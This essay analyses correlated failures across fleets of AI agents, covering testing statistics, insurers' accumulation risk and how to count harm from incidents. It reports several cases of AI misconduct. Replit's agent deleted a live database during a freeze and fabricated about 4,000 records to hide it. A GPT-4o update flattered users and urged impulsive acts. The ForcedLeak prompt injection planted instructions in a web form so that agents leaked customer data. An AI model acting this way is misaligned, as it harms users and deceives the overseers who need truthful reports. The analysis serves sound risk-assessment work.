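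Using the worst 5% of days also makes Fleet B look safer than it is, because 99 out of 100 of those days are ordinary days with a few more errors than usual. Over the worst 0.1% of days, the formula gives 50% of cases wrong, since the shared fault occurs on half of those days. Anyone who uses expected shortfall to limit large failures has to choose a fraction of days small enough for those failures to dominate the average.

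The theorem assumes that the shock either happens or doesn't, and that its average effect per agent is fixed. The remaining errors must be independent of one another and of the shock, and they must have the same distribution with a finite variance. The probability of the shock must not exceed the fraction w. Fleet B meets these conditions, except that a case can't go wrong twice on the same day, which changes the result negligibly.

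Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they mark the paper as preliminary, the views as their own, and all the numerical parameters as illustrative. In their example, the independent harm averages 0.15 and a shock of size 1 has a probability of 3%. The mean harm is 0.18, while the expected shortfall, which is the average harm over the worst 5% of outcomes, is 0.75. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents gives an expected shortfall of 0.752, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents.

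The paper's status matters little for the theorem, because the proof is short and easy to check. It matters much more for anyone who wants to take a shock probability from the paper, because the paper doesn't give one. Nagaraj and Lee present the theorem as the counterpart of Vasicek and Gordy's result about loan portfolios, which says that losses particular to each borrower average out but losses from the state of the economy don't.

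Theorem 2.4 also assumes that agents don't react to each other. Nagaraj and Lee relax this in a later result, where each agent adds a fraction r of its peers' average harm to its own. Both the mean and the expected shortfall then grow by a factor of 1/(1−r), so r = 0.5 doubles them. Copies of a customer service agent that handle separate conversations probably have an r close to zero. A fleet whose agents read and act on each other's output could have a considerably higher r.

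They also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model, prompt or tool, if r rises for all of them under stress. In their example, r is normally 0.1 but has a 3% chance of rising to 0.6. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% is then 0.292, against a mean of 0.173. They conjecture that r rises under stress, and say no experiment has tested this. If the conjecture is right, the definition of a fleet as agents with a common part would leave out some agents that fail together.

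### How much a clean test run can establish

If an agent passes all n independent cases in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its true error rate. An agent with error probability p passes all n cases with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. They credit it to Hanley and give it for series of more than 30 patients.

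A clean run of 3,000 cases therefore supports a limit of 3/3,000 = 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Fleet A passes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, which is consistent with the rule.

If the company tests Fleet B on all 3,000 cases in one day, with the same model, prompt, tools and configuration as the live agent, the shared fault will almost certainly be absent. The error rate during the test will then be 0.05%, and Fleet B will pass with probability 22%. That makes it more than four times as likely to pass as Fleet A, although their long-run error rates are practically the same.

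A company may also allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%. The table compares three versions of the test, each completed in one day.

| Test | Fleet A passes | Fleet B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% |
| 3,000 cases, up to 3 failures allowed | 65% | 93% |
| 100,000 cases, up to 100 failures allowed | 53% | 99.95% |

The largest test favours Fleet B most, because more cases give a more precise estimate of the error rate on the day of the test, and that rate is well below the threshold on nearly every day. The estimate is correct for that day, but it is a mistake to apply it to days when the agent may behave differently.

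Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would estimate the average equally well. Correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (n−1)ρ, so the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ].

For 3,000 cases and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000/1,500.5, or about two independent cases. A million cases on the same day would also give about two, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

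The figure of two applies only to the estimate of the overall average. All 3,000 cases provide information about scattered errors, but they amount to a single observation of the shared fault, because the fault is either present that day or absent. One clean day shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault occurs on fewer than 95% of days.

Spreading the test over time helps somewhat. If the company runs 100 cases a day for 30 days, it has 30 observations of the shared fault, and 30 days without the fault put an upper bound of about 10% a day on its probability. That bound is still 200 times Fleet B's actual rate of 0.0005 a day. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is no higher than that rate would take 3/0.0005 = 6,000 days without the fault, or more than sixteen years.

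No vendor could run that test on an unchanged agent. Fin received a new answering model in March 2026, which makes it doubtful that earlier fault-free days still count. Ten fleets with the same fault rate could in principle supply 6,000 days of observation in 600 days, but they would have to fail independently, which is hard to claim if they use the same underlying model.

### Tests that may not be independent

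The rule of three assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor doubts this assumption. Their model has two parameters, the probability x that the software fails on any one test and the probability that it fails a test if it failed the previous one. The tests are independent if the second probability equals x, and they all have the same result if it is 1.

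In that extreme case, the software passes any number of tests with probability 1−x. If x is one in a thousand, it would have the same 99.9% chance of passing three tests or three million, so tests after the first would provide no new information.

Assessors are seldom sure that tests are either independent or identical. Salako and Zhao therefore start from an assessor's beliefs and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with them. In one example, the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. The assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. As failure-free tests accumulate, an assessor who assumed independence would become almost certain that the system meets its target. The lowest confidence consistent with the first assessor's beliefs also rises at first, but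 then falls towards zero.

The fall occurs, although no test has failed, because even a good system with independent failures should fail eventually. If it fails once in 20,000 demands, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 tests. A bad system whose tests all have the same result would pass them nearly every time. Once the clean run is long enough, strong correlation becomes the better explanation for it. Salako and Zhao mention that this could arise in practice if the test cases are too easy or if the procedure that marks the results misses failures.

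Their calculation is deliberately pessimistic: it places the assessor's doubts where they reduce confidence the most, so the result is a lower limit on confidence and not a recommended estimate. Their model also leaves out software updates that add or remove faults, which are an obvious way for Fleet B to acquire its shared fault. The calculation therefore supports the general warning about correlated tests but can't be used to derive a figure for Fleet B.

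*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming that tests are independent sometimes has little or no effect on an assessment and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore. It also finds that a system with no failures can earn less confidence than one with some. A plausible reason is that a few scattered failures show that the tests are hard enough to fail and that failures are detected.

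The rule of three may be too strict, since a company usually knows more than its own count of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends forming an initial estimate from all the available information and updating it with the data, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

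This is good advice, and a vendor may well know how often its past prompt edits or tool changes went wrong. But a short clean record would do little to correct a mistaken initial estimate. Suppose a vendor starts with an estimate of 0.0005 a day and gives it the weight of 2,000 days of experience. After a full year without a shared fault, the updated estimate is 1/2,365, or about 0.00042, which still depends almost entirely on the initial estimate. A vendor that started with an estimate ten times lower and gave it ten times the weight would also end the year close to where it started, so the clean record could not show which vendor was right.

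### What the threshold does control

A per-case test can catch a shared fault that is already active in the version being tested. If a bad prompt edit makes the agent fail every case, a single test case will expose it. If a fault affects one case in twenty, a test of 50 cases has a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. The small test sets that Anthropic recommends for its coding agent can therefore prevent some large failures, if teams run them after every change and in the configuration customers will use.

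How much testing helps Fleet B depends on where its shared faults come from. If half of them arrive with new versions and testing stops nine out of ten of those, the daily probability that the whole fleet fails drops from 0.0005 to 0.000275, or from about once in five and a half years to once in ten. Passing 3,000 test cases doesn't protect against the remaining faults, which appear after the test or only under conditions it didn't include. For example, an outside supplier might change a tool, or a rule about dates might go wrong at the end of a month.

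The threshold also limits expected harm if the company knows the true long-run average. The expected number of wrong cases is the number of cases multiplied by the average error rate, whether or not the failures are correlated. With a 0.1% threshold, the expected total for either fleet is at most 3,650 wrong cases a year. Someone who cares only about this total needs no other rule, but they would still need a better way to estimate the average than a short test.

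A limit on the true average even places some limit on large events. The area under the F–N curve is the expected harm, and the curve never rises as n increases. The values F(1) to F(n) are therefore all at least as large as F(n), so n × F(n) can't exceed the total area. For a fleet of 10,000 customers at the 0.1% threshold, this gives

F(n) ≤ 3,650/n.

This limit has the form of a criterion line with the neutral slope of −1. At n = 10,000, it allows 0.365 events a year, or one failure of the whole fleet every 1,000 days. A fleet could reach the limit only if it made no scattered errors. Fleet B has 0.18 such events a year, about half the limit.

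However, the line moves up as the fleet grows. With 100,000 customers, the same threshold allows 36,500 wrong cases a year, and the limit becomes 36,500/n. The whole fleet may still fail once every 1,000 days, but each failure now harms ten times as many customers. A per-case threshold sets the same maximum frequency for a failure of the whole fleet whatever the fleet's size, whereas a fixed line with slope −1 would require these larger failures to be ten times as rare.

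## Evidence that agents fail together

The rate of Fleet B's shared fault, one day in 2,000, was made up for the example. Real agents can share faults at three levels. Copies within one deployment share a prompt and tools, agents from many companies may share one provider's model, and models from competing providers may make similar mistakes despite sharing no components. The best evidence for prompts, tools and single models comes from developers' accounts of their own incidents. For competing providers, it comes from tests and a simulated market.

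### One deployment's prompt and tools

On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make the agent less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, and weeks of internal testing before release had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran broader tests and found a 3% drop in quality for two of the agent's models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The Decoder reports that every change to the prompt must now pass a broad set of tests for each model.

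Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse that spring. One altered the agent's default reasoning effort, and the other introduced a bug that cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once after an idle period. Anthropic says each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it didn't reproduce the problems in its tests or in its staff's own use of the agent.

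A 3% drop is hard to detect in testing. If the figure means three percentage points, a pass rate might fall from 80% to 77%. A company would need about 2,900 independent test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. In a fleet that handles 10,000 cases a day, the same fall would add 300 failures a day, or about 1,200 over four days, whereas Fleet A would almost never make 30 errors in a day. A shared fault can therefore cause far more failures than chance would, even if the agent still gets most cases right. But the 3% is a fall in test scores and doesn't show how many programmers lost work or money.

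Agents can also share a weakness in their tools. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, which collects potential customers' details from a company's website. An agent that later read the entry might follow the instructions and send customer data to the attacker. The flaw, known as ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

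Trout and colleagues write that ForcedLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that exposed CRM data, affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce. The Hacker News (2025) and Paganini (2025) report that it affected only organisations that had Web-to-Lead switched on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes a theft that attackers could have carried out, and reports that Salesforce has since fixed the flaw. One defect thus exposed many companies at once, but because exposure is not itself a loss, an F–N curve of actual harm would not include it.

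Attackers could target a shared prompt. Trout and colleagues describe an attack on Lilli, an internal AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. In two hours, an autonomous agent gained access to a database that would have let it rewrite the platform's system prompts. This attack, too, created an opportunity for a large failure but did not cause one.

Incidents can't show how independent an agent's errors are in normal operation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions are correlated. He found no detectable correlation when answers were drawn independently, but he did find one when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or a few-shot prompt (one that contains a few worked examples).

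This is roughly the difference between Fleet A and Fleet B, and it supports treating a shared prompt as a cause of correlated errors across otherwise unrelated cases. It is weaker evidence that the other errors are independent, because a test of ordinary size could easily miss a correlation so small that it matters only in a large fleet.

### One provider's model

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April staff could tell from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.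 Some users therefore had the faulty version for four or five days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had done well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

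A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the test counted some failures as successes. Salako and Zhao warned about this kind of marking error.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. This shows how many people a default model can reach, but the post doesn't say how many received sycophantic answers. It says such answers can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but reports no specific injury. ChatGPT was also mainly answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. An agent with the same tendency might grant refunds it should refuse, but the incident provides no evidence of this.

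*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a longer incident that summer, when three faults overlapped in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 18 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
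| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | late August to 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The routing error at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

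These percentages are compatible because people send many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. Anthropic's errors were not independent, though, because after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

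The fault also affected customers of the same model very unevenly. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and was below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A vendor that used Sonnet 4 through Google was almost unaffected, while one that bought it directly from Anthropic could have had one request in six misrouted. Agents that share a model can still avoid some of each other's failures if the model runs on different servers.

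Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks and releases to small groups, but it began investigating only in late August, after weeks of user complaints. Early reports had looked like the usual variation in feedback. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because Claude can recover, some of the tasks behind the 16% of requests that went to the wrong server probably still ended well.

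The clearest losses that Trout and colleagues describe each involve a single customer. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and courts ordered the airline to honour it. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. A shared model could repeat such a mistake for thousands of customers, but neither case shows this happening. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached far more people, but we have no count of how many suffered a loss.

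### Similar errors in competing providers' models

Models from two companies can run on separate servers with different prompts and still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for shared behaviour among seven models that traded in an imaginary financial market. The models faced 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its trades.

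A sensible trader buys when the price is too low, so good models will make similar trades. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap and subtracted that response. They then calculated the correlation in the remaining behaviour for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two answers is better. Both measures significantly predicted correlation (p ≤ 0.001), and the regressions explained 48% to 58% of its variation. Having the same provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39). The researchers conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

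The result for providers is less certain than it sounds. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the text and the number of pairs imply seven. Whichever model was left out, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary regression would overstate the certainty of the results for both providers and capability.

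The study measures the behaviour left over after the subtraction. This isn't strictly error, either, because it includes reasonable responses to news or a shortage of cash. It is a problem only if it pushes the price the wrong way. Ross and colleagues estimate that even a very large group of models would retain about half of a single model's variance in this behaviour (0.010 out of 0.021), because the shared part doesn't average out.

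To see when agreement does damage, the researchers simulated a market for a single asset whose true value changed twice in 100 rounds. Models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of traders that were models increased. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round with the same message, that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and traders should use a lower figure. In markets where models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the level with noise traders alone. The share of orders in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

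The experiment shows that the same misleading text could make both Google's and Anthropic's models fail. It doesn't show them failing together in one market, because each simulated market contained only one of these models. The comments included instructions, so part of the effect may come from the models' tendency to follow instructions rather than from poor judgement. Agents in different fleets could be vulnerable to the same misleading text if they read the same news source.

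*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted wrong answers directly, comparing more than 350 models. According to a summary by Ross and colleagues, models agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers, and shared architectures drove the agreement. That figure is hard to compare with others because researchers define agreement in different ways. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 of the same questions, and they choose the same wrong answer on 6 of those. Their agreement is 60% as a share of the 10 questions both got wrong, but 30% as a share of each model's 20 wrong answers.

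| Measure of agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if both are wrong | 6/10 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if at least one is wrong | 6/30 | 20% |
| Correlation between one being wrong and the other being wrong | (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 | 0.38 |
| How often both are wrong, compared with independent errors | 0.10/0.04 | 2.5 times |

Kim and colleagues' 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses a similar measure and reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by all pairings in which at least one model is wrong, which gives a lower figure for the same answers. It also warns that raw agreement depends on how plausible the wrong options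 are. With four options, models that chose among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time, but if one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it.

In the Colombian study, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models had failed independently and each had been right only 70% of the time, the majority would have been right on about 95%. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions.

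*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different providers agreed with the recorded preference 91–93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, which supports Ross and colleagues' result for a different task.

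For a judge that is wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that a second judge with the same error rate will share about 60% of its mistakes. Wrong labels could produce a similar correlation even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Suppose that 5% of the recorded preferences are wrong and that each judge independently makes mistakes in 3% of cases. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and their errors will look more correlated.

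This matters for Goel and colleagues' claim, in *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (2025), that capable models fail more alike. Ross and colleagues found something similar in trading scenarios that have no answer key, so wrong labels can't explain their result.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the highest correlation, but its measure is the hardest to interpret. It reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they have in common is a lack of information. The comparison with humans is therefore useful only if the humans faced similar questions and had about as much information as the models.

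*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds little evidence, because it compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on only 46 science questions. All four models failed on six of the questions, but their tendency to give the same answer was not statistically significant. Answer format can also distort such comparisons. Across 24 models, Ali found that the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, which depended on one small model.

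These studies measure how strongly errors by different providers' models correlate on the same questions, while the ρ in the fleet calculations is the correlation between failures in different customers' cases. Even a perfect measurement of the first would not give ρ. If two vendors' agents both mishandle an unusual refund request that turns up once a month, their errors are highly correlated in the studies' sense, but each failure harms only one customer. A large event requires many customers to bring the same kind of case at about the same time, which could happen if a tax rule changed overnight and every provider's model had learned the old one.

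### A map of shared dependencies

Insurers want to know which failures could affect many of their customers at once. Trout and colleagues list six sources of this "accumulation risk", including parts that agents share and outside events that could affect them together.

| Source | Extent or example | How a failure could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking | An outage disables agents that run there |
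| Model providers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80% | A flawed update or a withdrawn model affects every product built on it |
| Application developers and tools | Agentforce; a few payment platforms | A bug or bad setting affects all of a developer's customers |
| Weaknesses common to the technology | Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools | One method of attack works on many companies' agents |
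| Law | A single appeal ruling | Many companies become liable for the same practice |
| Interaction between agents | Feedback loops | One agent's behaviour changes another's, which changes the first |

The market for model providers is clearly concentrated, but the 80% figure doesn't come from a full count of agents. In their summary, Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on the three companies. Elsewhere they describe 80% as a share of the market, which might mean spending. They also list the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the things that nobody systematically tracks.

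If the three providers had equal shares, each would serve about 27% of agents, so their combined 80% share doesn't mean that one fault could reach 80% of agents. A fault at one provider would usually affect fewer than 27%, because each provider offers several models and may run the same model on several platforms, as Anthropic's routing error showed.

Trout and colleagues mention two factors that reduce the risk from a single provider. Providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Backups help most in an outage, when the main model has visibly stopped. They help less with faults like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the models kept answering and it took days or weeks to recognise the problem. Trout and colleagues observe that agents often fail silently. They also point out that companies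 replace much of their software every few months, which removes old flaws but can also introduce new ones.

Several contributors would benefit from a larger insurance market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others come from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. They have a commercial reason to present large losses as likely enough to need insurance but manageable enough for insurers to cover. The contributors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all contributors endorse every claim. The insurance contributors' commercial interest matters less for the map, which readers can check against known products, than for any estimate of how often the failures will occur. The study gives no such estimate for a defect at a model provider.

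### From incidents to a frequency

To put these incidents on an F–N curve, an analyst would need the number of victims in each and the number of years in which comparable fleets could have failed. OpenAI's account comes closest to providing a rate. The company says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the update it withdrew was one of the five, the failure rate was 20% per update, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. That rate is for degraded answers from one company's chatbot, not for harm from agents.

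The incidents also differ from the fault in Fleet B, which makes every case fail for one day. The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted from about four days to six weeks, and most of them made some answers worse without making the system useless. A more realistic fault might make a few per cent of cases fail for several weeks. If an extra 3% of cases failed for 30 days, a fleet with 10,000 cases a day would have 9,000 extra failures, nearly as many as Fleet B has in its one bad day. Staff would also find the cause much harder to recognise.

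Published incidents are a poor sample of all incidents. Companies decide what to disclose, and Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Unnoticed faults are never published, so a count of published cases will probably be too low. The average size of those cases may be too high, because a fault that reaches millions of people is more likely to attract attention. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also considers such accumulated losses difficult to model with existing methods.

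Better records could greatly improve estimates of the probability of complete failure, and fairly quickly. If 100 vendors each ran a fleet like Fleet B, they would have about 18 complete failures a year in total, on average. If a year passed without any, we could infer that the daily probability was below about 0.00008, roughly a sixth of the rate in the example. This inference would require the fleets to fail independently and every vendor to report its failures, including those that customers never noticed. Trout and colleagues say that developers and the companies that use their systems already hold detailed logs of their own failures. They propose that insurers combine such data in a shared database and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

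## What counts as one failure and who counts as a victim

A shared database of incidents would help only if every company counted events and victims the same way. An F–N curve requires a victim count for each event and a rule for separating one event from the next. After an explosion both are usually clear, because the victims died in one place at about the same time. A software fault can harm people in several countries over several months, and some of them may never notice.

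### Units of harm

A customer service agent may delay a reply, refuse a refund it should have paid, or show one customer's records to another. An agent that gives health advice could contribute to an injury. There are no accepted weights for comparing these harms, and HSE found none even for different kinds of death.

Suppose Fleet B's shared fault occurs and all 10,000 customers get a wrong result that day. For 8,000 of them, the result is only a day's delay. Another 1,900 each lose a $50 refund, and the agent shows the remaining 100 customers' records to strangers. An analyst could record the day in several ways.

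| Method | Entry for the day |
|---|---|
| Separate curves | 8,000 delays, 1,900 refused refunds, 100 leaks |
| Money, with a delay at $1 and a leak at $100 | $113,000 |
| Money, with a delay at $1 and a leak at $10,000 | $1,103,000 |
| People with a leaked record or a loss of at least $10 | 2,000 |
| People with a leaked record or a loss of at least $100 | 100 |

With a separate curve for each kind of harm, the analyst doesn't have to compare a refund with a leak. But each curve needs its own limit, and an event that causes several kinds of harm can come close to every limit without exceeding any. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025), which regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, has this gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident with 50 serious injuries and $900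 million in damage would meet neither condition.

Converting all the harm to money puts it on one plot, the FD curve that engineers already use for financial damage. Unlike the refunds, the leaks aren't easy to price, and the value chosen for them largely determines the result. In the example, raising it from $100 to $10,000 per leak makes the total almost ten times as large. A dollar total also treats one customer who loses $95,000 the same as 1,900 customers who lose $50 each, a difference that an F–N curve is meant to show.

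The measured size of a failure also depends on whose money the analyst counts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Its classification rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*, measure economic impact by the firm's own costs and losses, such as compensation, extra staff and lost revenue. If a bank's agent wrongly withheld $95,000 in refunds and nobody complained, the bank might record no cost.

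Counting people whose harm exceeds a minimum has a precedent in chemical safety. O'Donnell counts people who suffer a specified level of harm, which need not be death. When HSE advises on new housing near a chemical plant, it starts from the chance that a person there receives "a dangerous dose, or worse". The analyst has to choose the minimum. In the example, raising it from $10 to $100 removes all 1,900 refused refunds from the count. Everyone above the minimum counts equally, so a customer whose address leaked counts as much as one with a broken leg.

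DORA's client count has no such minimum. The European Commission includes every client who could not use the service or whom the incident "adversely impacted", and a day's delay probably qualifies. The count also includes people named as beneficiaries in a client's contract, but not strangers. If an agent sent a client's payment to the wrong person and then wrongly reported that person for fraud, the person would not count.

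For most customer service agents, the best choice is probably to count the people whose harm exceeds a modest minimum, and to add a second curve for physical injury if the agent could cause any. This keeps people on the horizontal axis and needs only one or two limits. Whoever draws the curve should state the minimum beside it, because units are easy to confuse. HSE's criterion covers accidents that kill 50 people, but O'Donnell at one point describes it as covering accidents that could harm 50, which would be a much stricter rule.

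N counts the people or organizations harmed, not the agents that fail. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 700 agents acted against one organization. Conversely, a single agent that deletes a shared database may harm every customer with records in it.

### One event or a hundred

Suppose a bad line in a prompt harms 50 customers a day, never the same customer twice, and the vendor finds it after 100 days. An analyst who groups harm by cause records one event with 5,000 victims, while one who groups it by day records 100 events with 50 victims each.

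If a fault like this occurs once a year, the first analyst's curve has F(n) = 1 up to n = 5,000, and the second's has F(n) = 100 up to n = 50. The area under each curve is 5,000, so the analysts agree on expected harm. Whether they also get the same score against a criterion line L/n^α depends on the line's slope. The score is the largest value of F(n) × n^α/L.

| Slope | Grouped by cause | Grouped by day |
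|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 × 5,000/L = 5,000/L | 100 × 50/L = 5,000/L |
| −2 | 1 × 5,000²/L = 25,000,000/L | 100 × 50²/L = 250,000/L |

Splitting an event into k equal parts multiplies its frequency by k and divides its size by k, so the score falls by a factor of k^(α−1). On a neutral line that factor is 1, so splitting doesn't change the score. On any steeper line, a vendor can improve its score by reporting one failure as several. O'Donnell warns that measures that give extra weight to large events can lead to inconsistent decisions if people use "salami slicing". A regulator who wants to be stricter about large events therefore has a greater need for a firm definition of an event.

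Grouping by day is a poor way to define one failure. It splits the prompt fault into a hundred events and combines unrelated failures into one. Fleet A makes about ten unrelated errors a day, which would count as one event with ten victims.

Grouping failures by cause avoids both mistakes, but the analyst must decide how far back to trace the cause. The 5,000 failures came from a line in the prompt. One could also blame the lack of a test that would have caught that line, or the tendency of language models to follow instructions too literally. If "language models make mistakes" counts as a cause, all the errors Fleet A ever makes belong to one event.

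HSE faced this problem with flammable chemicals, where the hazard could be defined as either the substance or its storage. HSE prefers to start from the storage, because that leads to practical measures such as keeping less of the substance or using a better tank. The same reasoning suggests tracing an agent's failures to the defect an engineer could repair, which here is the line in the prompt. The event then starts when the defect first harms someone and ends when the repair takes effect.

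The rule works less well when faults overlap, as they did in Anthropic's systems in the summer of 2025. A customer harmed by two faults is counted in two events, so the victim counts for all events can add up to more than the number of people harmed. The rule also depends on someone finding the cause. Until then, the 5,000 customers may look like 5,000 separate complaints, and the curve will be too low at large n.

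Repeat victims complicate the count within a single event. If the prompt fault affects 50 of 10,000 customers at random each day, it produces 5,000 wrong results in 100 days but harms only about 3,900 different people. If it always affects the same 50, perhaps because their accounts have an unusual setting, the event has 50 victims, each harmed 100 times. Both events produce the same number of wrong results, but counting people would rank the second far below the first.

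### How insurers group losses

Insurers have long argued about event boundaries because their policies often limit what they pay for each loss. An aggregation clause lets them treat several losses as one if, for example, the losses share a cause or result from a series of related acts. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The parties disagreed even though both attacks were part of one plan and hit neighbouring buildings on the same morning.

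If the same prompt fault costs each of the 5,000 customers $100, the total loss is $500,000. Under a policy where the vendor bears the first $10,000 of each event, the insurer pays $490,000 if the fault counts as one event and nothing if it counts as 100 events of $5,000 each. Under a policy that pays every loss in full up to $100,000 per event, the insurer pays $100,000 for one event and the whole $500,000 for 100. The vendor would therefore argue for one event under the first policy and 100 under the second.

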